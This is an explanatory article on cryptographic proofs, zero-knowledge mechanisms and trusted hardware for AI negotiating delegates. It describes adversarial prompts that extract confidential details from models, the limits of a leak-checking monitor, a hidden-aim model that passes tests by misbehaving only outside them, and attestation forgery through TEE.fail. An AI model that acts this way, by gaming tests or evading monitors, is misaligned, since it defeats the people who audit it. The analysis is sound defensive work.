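A succinct proof stays short, or grows only slowly, as the program gets longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how a designer first turns the program into equations in which numbers wrap around at a prime, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Multiplying two matrices becomes a large set of multiply-and-add equations. Operations that don't fit this form, such as softmax, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities, become a mixture of equations and lookups in a fixed table.

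The verifier must then check a huge number of equations without going through each one. Many systems use a protocol called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a long sum of a formula's values to a claim about its value at one random point. For example, suppose the prover claims that the values of f(x, y) = x + 2xy add up to 4 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up over y only and leaves x open, which gives 4x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 0 + 4 = 4, and is satisfied so far. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, so the prover must now justify 4 × 5 = 20.
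2. With x fixed at 5, the prover sends 5 + 10y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 again and gets 5 + 15 = 20. It picks y = 3, which gives 35.
3. The verifier calculates f(5, 3) once and gets 35.

If the prover had claimed a total of 6, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step, such as 6x. This differs from the correct formula, 4x, at every value except 0, so a random x would almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim, which the verifier would catch in the last step. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the protocol needs only 30 rounds. In a real system, the prover has already committed to all the program's intermediate values, and the verifier uses this commitment to check the formula at the final point.

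A short proof isn't necessarily zero-knowledge. The 4x in the first step already reveals something about the numbers it was computed from. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for auditing trained models, hides such messages by adding a random formula that the prover has committed to. Solberg (2026) leaves this masking out of *Sable* and warns that about 20,000 proofs would leak the contents of a secret model.

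Some proof systems also depend on public parameters that someone has to generate from a secret number. Anyone who keeps that number may be able to forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested proofs on language models with up to 70 billion parameters. It used public parameters generated on the spot and notes that a deployment would need an authenticated ceremony to produce them. If Ben's delegate generated the public parameters alone, Ana's would have no reason to believe its proofs.

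### Which model wrote this offer?

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To prove that a particular model wrote a reply, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then attaches to each reply a proof that the committed weights produce that reply when applied to the prompt.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve that does this for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is about 19 megabytes. A computer without a graphics card can check the proof in about 20 seconds, but producing it takes far more computation than producing the reply.

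Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists restrictions that Anthropic acknowledges. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens and does not cover random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Solberg adds that each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. His own system, Sable, covers a whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices, which depend on a number the client supplies. Sable is not zero-knowledge, so he recommends it for models whose weights are public.

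Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimals, and its results can vary with the hardware and with the other requests processed at the same time. One different token can change all the text after it. The provider must therefore serve the whole-number version, which is a slightly different model. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token first as the original did at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models still scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

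*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving the ordinary version by checking a random sample of the computation and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. This may be acceptable to a customer who wants to know whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper model, but it is much less useful to Ana's delegate, because changing one token can turn a price of 55 into 65. Stricter settings require more computation, and Song does not aim to catch small changes to the output.

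Delegates also need to hide the prompt. Anyone who checks a FlashProve proof needs to see the prompt as well as the answer, but the instructions to Ben's delegate may contain his lowest price. Song's design can keep both prompts and reasoning secret, so it fits a confidential negotiation best of the three systems, but it is also the least mature. It is described in a preprint by one independent researcher, and its main full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Song lists the proof of zero knowledge for that version as unfinished.

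### What a counterpart might want to check

Ana's and Ben's delegates could ask for assurances about money, software or intentions. A proof can provide these better when someone can write the claim as an exact condition on data the prover holds.

| Claim | Can a delegate prove it? | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| "My principal has at least 50" | Yes | A balance signed by a bank |
| "This output came from the model I committed to" | Yes, within the limits of current systems | A commitment made beforehand |
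| "An outside laboratory tested this same model" | Yes | A test report that names the commitment |
| "My model gets this score on texts you chose" | Yes, for models of moderate size | An agreed way to calculate the score |
| "My delegate has no hidden aims" | No | Someone must first define a checkable property |

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proofs of the model version as feasible and commercially useful. They would show whether an evaluation still applies to the model that is running. Without seeing the weights, the laboratory could check the proofs attached to the replies it received during testing. Ana's delegate could later check whether the proofs from Ben's delegate contain the same commitment.

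A delegate cannot prove the claim about hidden aims because there is no agreed formula that takes a model's weights and returns 1 if the model has a hidden aim. This problem is separate from the computation a proof requires and the size of the model. Canetti and colleagues observe that in many possible applications of zero-knowledge proofs, it is unclear exactly what statement one would want to prove. This matters because the verifier learns only that the exact statement is true. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) describe a similar limit for tasks stated in ordinary language, which people cannot always translate into a mathematical function.

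A delegate can prove a test result as a substitute for the claim itself. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor chooses the test texts and learns one measured value of a model its owner has committed to, but not the model's weights or training data. In principle, Ana's delegate could choose 1,000 practice negotiations and ask for proof that Ben's model proposed no payment to a third party in any of them. Her delegate should choose them only after Ben has committed to the model, so that he can't train it for the test. The proof would remove doubts about how Ben reported the result, but not about what the test measures, because a model that proposes such payments only outside the test would still pass.

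Proofs of model output also don't stop Ben's delegate from running the committed model on many versions of its hidden prompt and attaching a proof only to the most favorable answer. To prevent this, the delegate would have to commit to the prompt before the negotiation too, and each proof would have to refer to that commitment.

### The anchoring problem

Without the bank's signature, the proof would show nothing about Ana's balance. Her delegate could commit to the number 127 and prove that 127 is at least 50 even if Ana had no money. A zero-knowledge proof establishes a relation between pieces of data, so it supports a claim about the world only if a trusted source has vouched for some of that data. Finding such a source is the anchoring problem.

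As part of its claim, a delegate can prove that an authority signed the evidence. *ZKPROV* (2025) does this for the data behind a language model. An authority signs a description of a dataset, and the model's provider proves that the authority signed the description the provider has committed to. The verifier doesn't see the dataset, but still has to trust the authority to have described it correctly.

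Different claims need different trusted sources. A land registry could sign a record that Ben owns the workshop. A sensor with its own signing key might be enough for the temperature inside, although someone could distort the reading by holding a heater next to it. If Ben's delegate looks up typical rents with a search tool, a proof of inference can show that the model used the figure it received. Song explicitly offers no protection against such outside information being false.

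A proof about a model also needs an anchor. Gong, Liu and Li point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) that a proof of inference ties the output to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute a commitment like Sable's and check that it matches. If the model is secret, Ana's delegate needs someone such as the testing laboratory to tell it which commitment to expect.

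Even a genuine signature may certify less than the verifier wants to know. Ana could borrow 50 for a day, get a signed statement of her balance and pay the money back. She could also use the same balance to support offers to five different workshop owners. Ben's delegate could ask for a recent date, or for the bank to reserve the money until the negotiation ends, which would make the bank a participant in the deal. For some of the most important facts, such as the workshop being worth 70 to Ana, there is no outside party who can certify them.

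### Committing to a hidden bargaining rule

So far, both delegates have known the rule that turns their numbers into a result. Sometimes the rule itself is confidential. For example, a seller's pricing formula may reveal its costs. Canetti and colleagues studied this case in a paper originally titled *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*. In economics, a mechanism is a rule that maps participants' reports to an outcome.

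The poet Goethe once tried to find out the most a publisher would pay for a work. He gave his lawyer a sealed minimum price and asked the publisher for an offer. If the offer reached the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum, so the publisher had no reason to offer less than the work was worth to him. But the lawyer told the publisher the minimum, and the publisher offered exactly that.

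Goethe would not have needed the lawyer if he had used a cryptographic commitment. Suppose Ben's delegate commits to a price for the workshop, digit by digit, and Ana's delegate then reports 70. If the committed price is 70 or less, Ben's delegate opens the commitment and they trade at the committed price. If it is higher, Ben's delegate proves that it is at least 71, using the method from the bank balance example. Ana's delegate learns nothing more about the price, but it knows that Ben did not change it after hearing her number.

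Before reporting 70, Ana's delegate may also want to know that honesty is safe. A rule is incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting its type. A single fixed price always has this property for the buyer, but other rules may not. Canetti and colleagues give the example of two hidden prices, one for a half chance of getting an item and one for the other half:

- if half of the buyer's reported value is below the first price, there is no deal;
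- otherwise, if it is below the second price, the buyer pays the first price and gets the item with probability one half;
- otherwise, the buyer pays both prices and gets the item for certain.

Suppose the first price is 40 and the second is 20. If Ana reports her true value of 70, she gets nothing, because half of that is 35, which is below the first price. If she claims 80, she gets the workshop for 60 and gains 10. Now suppose the prices are 30 and 40. If she reports 70, she pays 30 for a half chance that is worth 35 to her, and no other report does better. Canetti and colleagues prove that the rule is incentive compatible exactly when the first price is no higher than the second.

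Ben's delegate therefore only has to prove that one hidden number is no greater than another. It shows that at every digit position, at least one of three things is true: the first price has a 0 there, the second price has a 1 there, or the first price has a 0 and the second a 1 at some higher position. Ana's delegate can then report 70 without knowing either price. When it gets the half chance, it learns that the first price is 30 and the second is above 35. If it had won the workshop for certain, it would have learned only the sum of the two prices.

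The general theorem covers any mechanism with any number of participants, under standard assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve. The designer first sends a message that commits to the mechanism and proves that it has the promised properties. Later, the designer sends a second message with the outcome and a proof that the designer followed the mechanism. The designer never has to reveal the mechanism, even afterwards. For instance, a designer matching students to schools could hide which of several well-known matching procedures it uses.

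A party cannot use the theorem to prove a false claim. Ben's delegate could not prove that the midpoint rule from the earlier example is incentive compatible, because Ben gains by overstating his cost. An incentive-compatible rule may still be a bad deal. A fixed price of 95 gives Ana no reason to lie, but she would not get the workshop. If she wants assurance about the price level, her delegate must ask for proof of that separately.

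The protocol also protects only one side's secrets. Ana's delegate still has to tell Ben's delegate that the workshop is worth 70 to her, and Ben will remember it when they next negotiate. In an earlier version of their paper, Canetti and colleagues described an extension that also hides the participants' reports. But hiding the reports without a mediator requires extra steps, which give participants new opportunities to manipulate the process, for example by making threats.

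## Can sealed hardware stand in for a trusted third party?

Ana's and Ben's delegates could also send both numbers to a single computer, which applies the pricing rule, returns "trade at 55" and erases the rest. Any computer could do this if both delegates trusted its owner. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is meant to remove the need for that trust by having the processor itself keep the owner out. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a separation of roles in which one company (perhaps Microsoft) runs the chip, another (perhaps Intel) secures it, and the customer (here, Ana) controls the data.

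### How a sealed program identifies itself

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, list the main properties of a TEE:

- Isolation: software outside the TEE, including the operating system, cannot read or change the program inside. It can communicate with the program only through a few defined channels.
- Protected memory: the processor encrypts whatever the program keeps in memory and guards it against changes.
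- Remote attestation: the processor can show someone far away which program is running inside.

With isolation and protected memory, Ben could own the computer and still not see Ana's number. But Ana's delegate is at the other end of a network connection and can't tell whether the computer has a TEE at all. Attestation settles this as follows:

1. The delegates agree on a program that applies the midpoint rule. Each calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
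2. Ana's delegate sends the computer a fresh nonce.
3. The processor hashes the program that is actually loaded and signs this hash together with the nonce. It signs with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.
4. Ana's delegate checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, that the hash is the expected one, and that the nonce is the one it sent.

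The signed statement is σ = Sign(Hash(program), nonce). Without the nonce, Ben could run the agreed program once and save the signed statement. He could then load a different program that records Ana's number, and show her delegate the old statement.

Ana's delegate must also be sure that its number goes to the sealed program and not to Ben's ordinary software. To ensure this, the program can generate a key pair inside the TEE and include the public key in the signed statement. Ana's delegate encrypts the 70 with that key, and only the sealed program can decrypt it.

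A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the agreed code contained an instruction to send Ana's number to Ben, the processor would still attest to it. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of this hardware for AI agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) note that attestation is useful only to someone who can interpret what was attested. This is easy for a ten-line pricing rule but harder when the TEE contains a whole system. Intel's SGX seals selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP seal an entire virtual machine. An existing delegate can move into a virtual machine with few changes, but its counterpart must then trust far more code.

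A TEE does not stop its owner from quitting, either. If Ben owns the computer, he can let his own delegate's copy of the result through and block Ana's, even though he cannot read the encrypted messages that leave it.

### A language model as the intermediary

The midpoint rule can be computed without AI. But suppose Ana's delegate has a confidential description of her project, and Ben's delegate has a confidential list of things he doesn't want done in his workshop. Deciding whether her project involves any of them takes reading and judgment, and nobody knows how to write that as a circuit for multiparty computation.

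Shumailov and colleagues proposed in January 2025 that a language model could act as the third party in such cases. They call the arrangement a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree beforehand on:

- the model;
- the prompt, for example "Does this project break any of these conditions?";
- limits on the inputs, such as a maximum length;
- limits on the output, such as "yes" or "no" and nothing else.

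The output limit gives strong protection. If the system blocks every answer except "yes" and "no", each answer can reveal at most one bit of information, however cleverly Ben's delegate words its input. This one-bit limit doesn't apply if the model may write a paragraph.

The model must also be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one run to the next. Otherwise Ben's delegate could come back next year and ask about Ana's project, or the model might treat Ana differently because of an earlier request. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a machine with an open model built into its circuits. The users X-ray the machine to check it against the blueprints, place it in a metal cage that blocks signals, and switch it off after each use to clear its memory.

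Delegates that use a model in sealed hardware rely on the model being competent and its surroundings being secure. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker basis for trust than the mathematical assumptions behind multiparty computation, which cryptographers have studied for decades. They expect cryptography may remain the better choice for small, well-defined tasks such as comparing two numbers. They also suggest combining the methods by having the model handle the unstructured material and write an exact rule, which a cryptographic protocol then applies.

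The delegates need to see the model's weights and all the code around it to check what they are trusting, so in practice they can use only open models. But anyone can download an open model and search for inputs that mislead it. Ben's delegate could try thousands of versions of his conditions on its own copy and submit the one that most reliably produces the answer he wants.

Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and it is not clear how well these protect data in use. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's H100 and H200 had no mechanism to keep data in their memory confidential or to ensure that nothing remained between runs, so an operator would have had to isolate the machine and turn it off and on again. But Forough and colleagues report in a 2026 survey that the H100's confidential mode extends protection to GPU memory. The two groups may be considering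 different threats, since a chip can block other software from reading its memory but leave the contents unencrypted, where someone who taps the hardware could read them. The H100 is the only Nvidia GPU among the six platforms in the survey, so the survey doesn't show how well later Nvidia GPUs protect data.

### The first full implementation

Duddu and He describe their system as the first to put this idea into practice. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a server with an Intel TDX processor and an H100 in confidential mode, and tested them on three tasks:

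- Questions about a document: one party submits a confidential text, and the others ask questions about it and receive only the answers.
- Shared categories: each party submits a set of records, and everyone learns which categories occur in all the sets. Three clinics might learn that they all prescribe anticoagulants, for example, but not which drugs the others use.
- Database search: one party holds a collection of texts, and the others ask questions that only some of these texts can answer.

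The hardware kept the server's operator from reading the data, but the model could still repeat confidential details in its answers. Duddu and He marked certain details as confidential and optimised adversarial prompts to extract them. They then added two defences. The first, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal calculations in the way most likely to cause a leak and trains the model to withhold the details anyway. The second is a separate model, Qwen3-8B, which checks every answer before release and rewrites it if it finds a leak.

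The table shows how many answers to adversarial prompts disclosed a confidential detail, verbatim or in paraphrase. Each range runs from the best to the worst of the three models.

| Task | No defence | Training only | Training and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Shared categories | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Database search | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |

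Another set of prompts asked for the details indirectly, for instance by having the model describe them or spell them out. Without defences, between 15% and 100% of answers leaked the details, compared with 1% to 5% with both training and the monitor. Training alone sometimes increased leakage. In the database search, it raised Gemma 2's leak rate from 67% to 89%, and adding the monitor cut the rate to 5%. Models can also leak without being attacked. In the shared-categories task, OLMo 2 without defences disclosed a confidential detail in 21% of its answers to ordinary requests.

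The results with both defences probably look better than they would in a negotiation. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who could make twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers also used software to find the confidential details, and it looked for names, places, dates, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers. Duddu and He did not count leaks of anything it missed, so they call their figures a lower bound. Ana's 70 is none of these, so her delegate would have to mark it as confidential itself. Finally, Qwen3-8B was both the monitor and the judge that decided whether a released answer had paraphrased something confidential. If it tends to miss certain paraphrases, those leaks could pass the monitor and also go uncounted. This problem does not affect the count of literal leaks, which the researchers found by matching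 text.

An outsider might also learn something without seeing any answer. The time a model takes to respond could reveal the length of its answer, so the system pads every answer to a fixed length. The records that the program opens during a database search could reveal the subject of the question. The system therefore reads every record in the same order each time, which reduced an observer's chance of picking out a relevant record from 63% to 5%. Because the system reads every record, search time doubles whenever the database doubles in size, and Duddu and He consider more than 100,000 records prohibitive.

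The defences reduced accuracy somewhat. In the shared-categories task, Gemma 2's score fell from 0.778 to 0.638 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the correct ones. In the other eight combinations of model and task, the score fell by at most 0.033 or rose slightly. The models also scored 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points lower on general tests of knowledge and common sense.

Checking the answers took longer than producing them. In the document task, the models took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to produce an answer, and the monitor took another 8.6 seconds to check it. Rewriting a flagged answer added 29.4 seconds, so a user would wait about 11 seconds for a clean answer and about 40 for a flagged one. The TEE itself accounts for little of this time, since its overhead was below 7% in other benchmarks. Processing more parties together reduced the time per party in the shared-categories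 task, where Gemma 2 took 6.0 seconds per party with two parties and 2.0 seconds with six.

Attestation took little time. The system spent about a minute hashing the model's weights at startup, and the hardware then signed statements that tied each output to the model and the inputs, which added at most 0.18% to the running time. When several parties used the system at once, one signature could cover them all. The program hashed each party's question and answer, combined the hashes in pairs until only one was left, and had the hardware sign it. Each party received only the few hashes it needed to recompute the signed value, and these revealed nothing about the other parties' questions.

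FlashProve establishes a similar link between a model and its output, but with a mathematical proof that takes a lot of computation. A TEE uses a signature instead, which takes much less but is only as trustworthy as the hardware that protects the key.

A signed statement contains private inputs only as hashes. This hides a long document but would not hide a small number, because Ben's delegate could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. To prevent this, Ana's delegate would have to attach a long random string to the 70 before submitting it.

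### Bargaining over a secret

Sometimes the secret is for sale. Suppose Ben has invented a woodworking tool that would be worth 100 with Ana's investment but only 60 if he develops it alone. Ana won't pay for a design she hasn't seen, but once she has, she can build the tool without paying. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow described this dilemma around 1960. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI agents bargain over the secret inside a TEE.

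In their model, if Ben reveals a part of the design worth x without protection, Ana can either pay a price P and gain x − P, or copy that part and gain x. Copying is better for her at any price above zero, whatever the value of x. Ben foresees this and reveals nothing, so he makes his 60, Ana gets nothing, and they miss a joint gain of 40.

With a TEE, the negotiation proceeds differently:

1. Ben gives the design to his delegate, and Ana gives hers a budget. Both delegates run inside the TEE.
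2. Ben's delegate shows the design to Ana's, which works out what it is worth.
3. They bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the design to Ana and the payment to Ben. Otherwise it deletes the whole session.

Ana could not forget a design on request, but the TEE can delete her delegate's copy and everything the delegate has concluded from it.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the delegates reach the Nash bargaining solution, which gives each side what it would have had without a deal plus half of the joint gain. Ben receives 60 + 20 = 80, and Ana keeps 20. In general, if a seller alone could realise a fraction α of the value, the price is (1 + α)/2 times the value. Both sides do better than they would without the TEE, so both choose to use it.

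Ben could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that his tool has certain properties, but Ana may not know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and is sold an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, because a competitor who learns that a problem has a solution may find one sooner. Ana's delegate can examine the whole design inside the TEE before deciding what matters.

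The delegates may make mistakes. If Ana's delegate offers too little, Ben's refuses and there is no sale, but if it offers too much, her budget limits the loss. Stephenson and colleagues calculate how much error Ana could tolerate if her delegate's overpayments and underpayments were random. Suppose inventions are worth anything from 0 to 100 and the seller's fair price is 60% of the value. Ana then comes out ahead on average as long as the largest possible error is below 40 without a budget limit, or below 60 with one. The budget limit helps less as the seller's share grows. At the 80% from Ben's example, the largest error must be below 20 without it and below about 22 with it.

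### How valuable a secret can be

Real TEEs have weaknesses, so Stephenson and colleagues also ask how valuable a secret can be before someone has a reason to break in. They spread the secret over several enclaves run by different providers, using secret sharing in which any k shares reveal the secret and fewer reveal nothing. However, k providers could break into their own enclaves and pool the shares.

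Let ω be the value of the secret. Each of the k providers would receive ω/k. Suppose each break-in has a probability p of being noticed, independently of the others, and that one discovery exposes the whole group. Every member then pays a penalty C. The group escapes only if all k break-ins go unnoticed, which has a probability of (1 − p)^k. Colluding does not pay if each provider's expected gain is no larger than its expected penalty:

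(1 − p)^k × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C.

Multiplying both sides by k and dividing by (1 − p)^k gives the largest value that the enclaves can safely protect:

ω ≤ Φ = kC(1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k.

The main text of *NDAI* gives this formula for Φ, but the inequality just before it uses p^k as the probability of getting caught. That is the probability that someone notices every break-in. The formula for Φ does not follow from this inequality, which would also mean that five enclaves give less protection than three. The appendix has the correct condition.

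If p is 0.5 and C is 10, the results are:

| Enclaves needed to recover the secret | Chance that the group escapes | Largest safe value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 210 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1,550 |

The bound rises steeply because each additional enclave halves the chance of escape and also divides the proceeds among more people.

Stephenson and colleagues make a rough real-world estimate using five cloud companies, any three of which could together recover the secret. They assume that a company caught breaking in would lose all its future profits from TEE services, about $7.5 billion, and that a single break-in has only a 0.5% chance of being noticed. This gives a limit of about $1 billion. To get this figure, they drop the assumption that break-ins are detected independently and suppose that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to notice, so that three break-ins are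 as risky as nine independent ones. With independent detection, the limit would be about $340 million.

### When one flaw opens every enclave

The figure of 1,550 depends on five separate break-ins, each with its own chance of discovery. If all five enclaves use the same processor design and one flaw compromises them all, the break-ins are detected together or not at all, so extra enclaves no longer reduce the chance of escaping detection. If the five providers still have to cooperate, the condition becomes (1 − p) × ω/5 ≤ p × C, and the largest safe value falls to 50. If one attacker can use the flaw alone and keep everything, it falls to 10, the same as for a single enclave. Even that value assumes that the attacker stands to lose C, and an outsider with no cloud business to protect may have much less to lose.

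Using several cloud providers doesn't guarantee independence, because they may all buy their processors from Intel. Using several products from one manufacturer doesn't guarantee it either. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on the same Intel-signed component. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes a comparable case from February 2025, when Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code. Delegates could spread their shares across chips from different manufacturers, but this would help only against flaws that the manufacturers don't have in common.

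### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on commercial TEEs. All three require physical access to the server, where the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Products affected | Type of memory | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
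| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |

The Battering RAM attack costs €50, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap needs only second-hand electronics. TEE.fail extended this type of attack to DDR5, the newer memory used in the latest server products from Intel and AMD.

TEE.fail matters to delegates mainly because it undermines attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine with the highest trust rating. Someone with such a key can sign a statement that a program is running in a TEE when it is running outside one. Ana's delegate would see a valid signature, the expected hash and its own fresh nonce, while Ben read her number from the screen. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the processor's TEE, so the researchers could also pass Nvidia's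 attestation checks while running programs on an unprotected GPU.

The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel considers WireTap outside its threat model because the attacker has direct access to the hardware. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning countermeasures. A quick repair is also unlikely. Server TEEs can encrypt up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes in earlier SGX chips for personal computers, but their encryption is weaker. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot strengthen it in existing processors with an update.

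The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, but it does not protect Ana if the server is in Ben's workshop. Her delegate can use attestation to check which program is running, but not where. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in several blockchain services, which use TEEs so that users do not have to trust whoever operates the machines. Some of these services now check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors whose location they know. Stephenson and colleagues also recommend supplementing the TEE with a location check.

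These attacks also weaken the argument for splitting a secret, because they may be hard to notice. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM device can stay in place unnoticed, and Chuang and colleagues showed that the operator of one blockchain service could have profited from their attack without detection. If the chance of noticing a break-in is 1% instead of 50%, and C is still 10, five enclaves can safely protect a value of only about 2.6.

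Ana and Ben would therefore still need a third party, but it would do less than Szabo's ideal intermediary. A cloud company that neither of them controls would have to keep people from tampering with its servers, but it would not have to handle the two numbers in readable form. A curious employee would have to physically open a server to see them, whereas on an ordinary machine the employee could just copy a file.

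The delegates could also keep their data private from each other by using a cloud company instead of sealed hardware. *Secure Agents* (Khambhati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial cloud customer that the parties control jointly through multiparty computation. This customer sends instructions to cloud services, and no single party can see the confidential details in them. The parties use multiparty computation only to issue the instructions, so the cloud does the actual computing at normal speed. However, Ana's and Ben's delegates still have to trust the cloud service that processes their data.

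## What do these methods cost in time and computation?

Ana's and Ben's delegates can use cryptography to settle a price by exchanging a few kilobytes. Having a language model study confidential documents from both sides takes far more time and computation. Encrypted computation makes a model hundreds of times slower, so for long documents only sealed hardware keeps the time and computation close to normal.

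### Comparing two numbers

The size of a garbled circuit depends on how many AND gates it has. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Modern garbling needs two 16-byte encrypted rows, or 32 bytes, for each AND gate, and no table for an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its inputs differ. The digit-by-digit comparison can be built with one AND gate per binary digit and a few XOR gates. Comparing two 32-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4 billion, therefore takes 32 AND gates, or about 1 kilobyte (32 × 32 bytes). Ana's and Ben's numbers have seven binary digits, so comparing them takes only 224 bytes.

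The full midpoint rule also adds the two numbers and blanks out the price if there is no deal. Each of these steps takes about 32 more gates, which brings the total to 3 kilobytes. The oblivious transfers for Ben's digits add a few more kilobytes. If Ben's delegate demanded 100 copies of the circuit to catch cheating, the tables would take up about 300 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. An ordinary computer garbles millions of gates per second, so the delegates would spend most of their time waiting for network messages.

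### Running a whole language model

A model with 7 billion parameters does about 7 billion multiplications to produce each token, because it uses nearly every parameter in a multiplication. Garbled circuits are impractical at this scale. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by long multiplication takes at least 64 AND gates, so the tables for a single token would fill at least 14 terabytes. Designers use secret sharing or homomorphic encryption instead, because both handle multiplication much more efficiently.

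The often-quoted figure of five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B comes from PUMA, a 2023 system in which three servers computed on secret shares. PUMA assumed that all three servers followed the protocol and that no two of them pooled their shares. Duddu and He likewise put the reported overhead of cryptographic inference at hundreds of seconds per token. A model that reasons at length before it answers can easily produce 10,000 tokens, which would take about 35 days at five minutes per token.

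Newer systems are much faster. Sigma's developers reported running the larger Llama2-13B in about 44 seconds with multiparty computation between two servers. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 seconds per output token for Llama-2-7B with homomorphic encryption on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards. At that rate, 10,000 tokens would take 3.8 days.

This is still very slow. In Solberg's tests, an unprotected model with 32 billion parameters produced 21 tokens per second on one graphics card. Park and colleagues' encrypted model is less than a quarter of that size, but it takes about 700 times as long per token and uses eight cards. The comparison is rough because the cards differ, but the result is within the range given by Forough and colleagues, who put the overhead of homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation (MPC) at 100 to 10,000 times.

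### Why multiparty computation is slow

Parties that hold secret shares can add and multiply large tables of numbers with little communication. The non-linear steps between these multiplications need more communication, because each requires its own protocol with several rounds of messages. Softmax, for example, needs exponentials and a division, and other steps need square roots or comparisons.

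Each round has to wait for the previous one, so the delays add up. A model with 32 layers that needs 30 rounds per layer would need 960 rounds per token. If a message takes half a millisecond, as it might between servers in the same building, the delay is about half a second per token. If Ana's and Ben's delegates are on different continents and a message takes 100 milliseconds, they wait 96 seconds per token, however fast their computers are. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of MPC's overhead to communication between the parties.

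Recent systems cut the number of rounds by preparing more in advance. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses function secret sharing, which splits a function between two servers in such a way that neither piece reveals anything by itself. Each server had one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. They processed 128 tokens with BERT-large in 3.0 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for Sigma, the best earlier system of this type. The costs for one run were:

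- 2.4 gigabytes of messages between the servers;
- 37 gigabytes of key material, which took 2.5 seconds to generate beforehand.

Sending 2.4 gigabytes takes about 6 seconds at 400 megabytes per second, the speed the researchers assume for a wide-area network. A home connection would be much slower. The delegates also need keys, which must come from someone they both trust or from a further protocol between them.

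These BERT-large timings don't apply to LLaMA-7B, which has about twenty times as many parameters and generates text instead of classifying it.

Another drawback of MPC, according to Park and colleagues, is that the computing parties must not collude. Collusion is a concern when customers hire two or three servers to process their data. If Ana's and Ben's delegates ran the protocol themselves, Ana's delegate would have no reason to help Ben's discover her secrets, but each delegate would need its own graphics card and a fast connection to the other.

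### Why homomorphic encryption is slow

Homomorphic encryption needs few messages, so network delay hardly matters. The computation itself is what takes so long.

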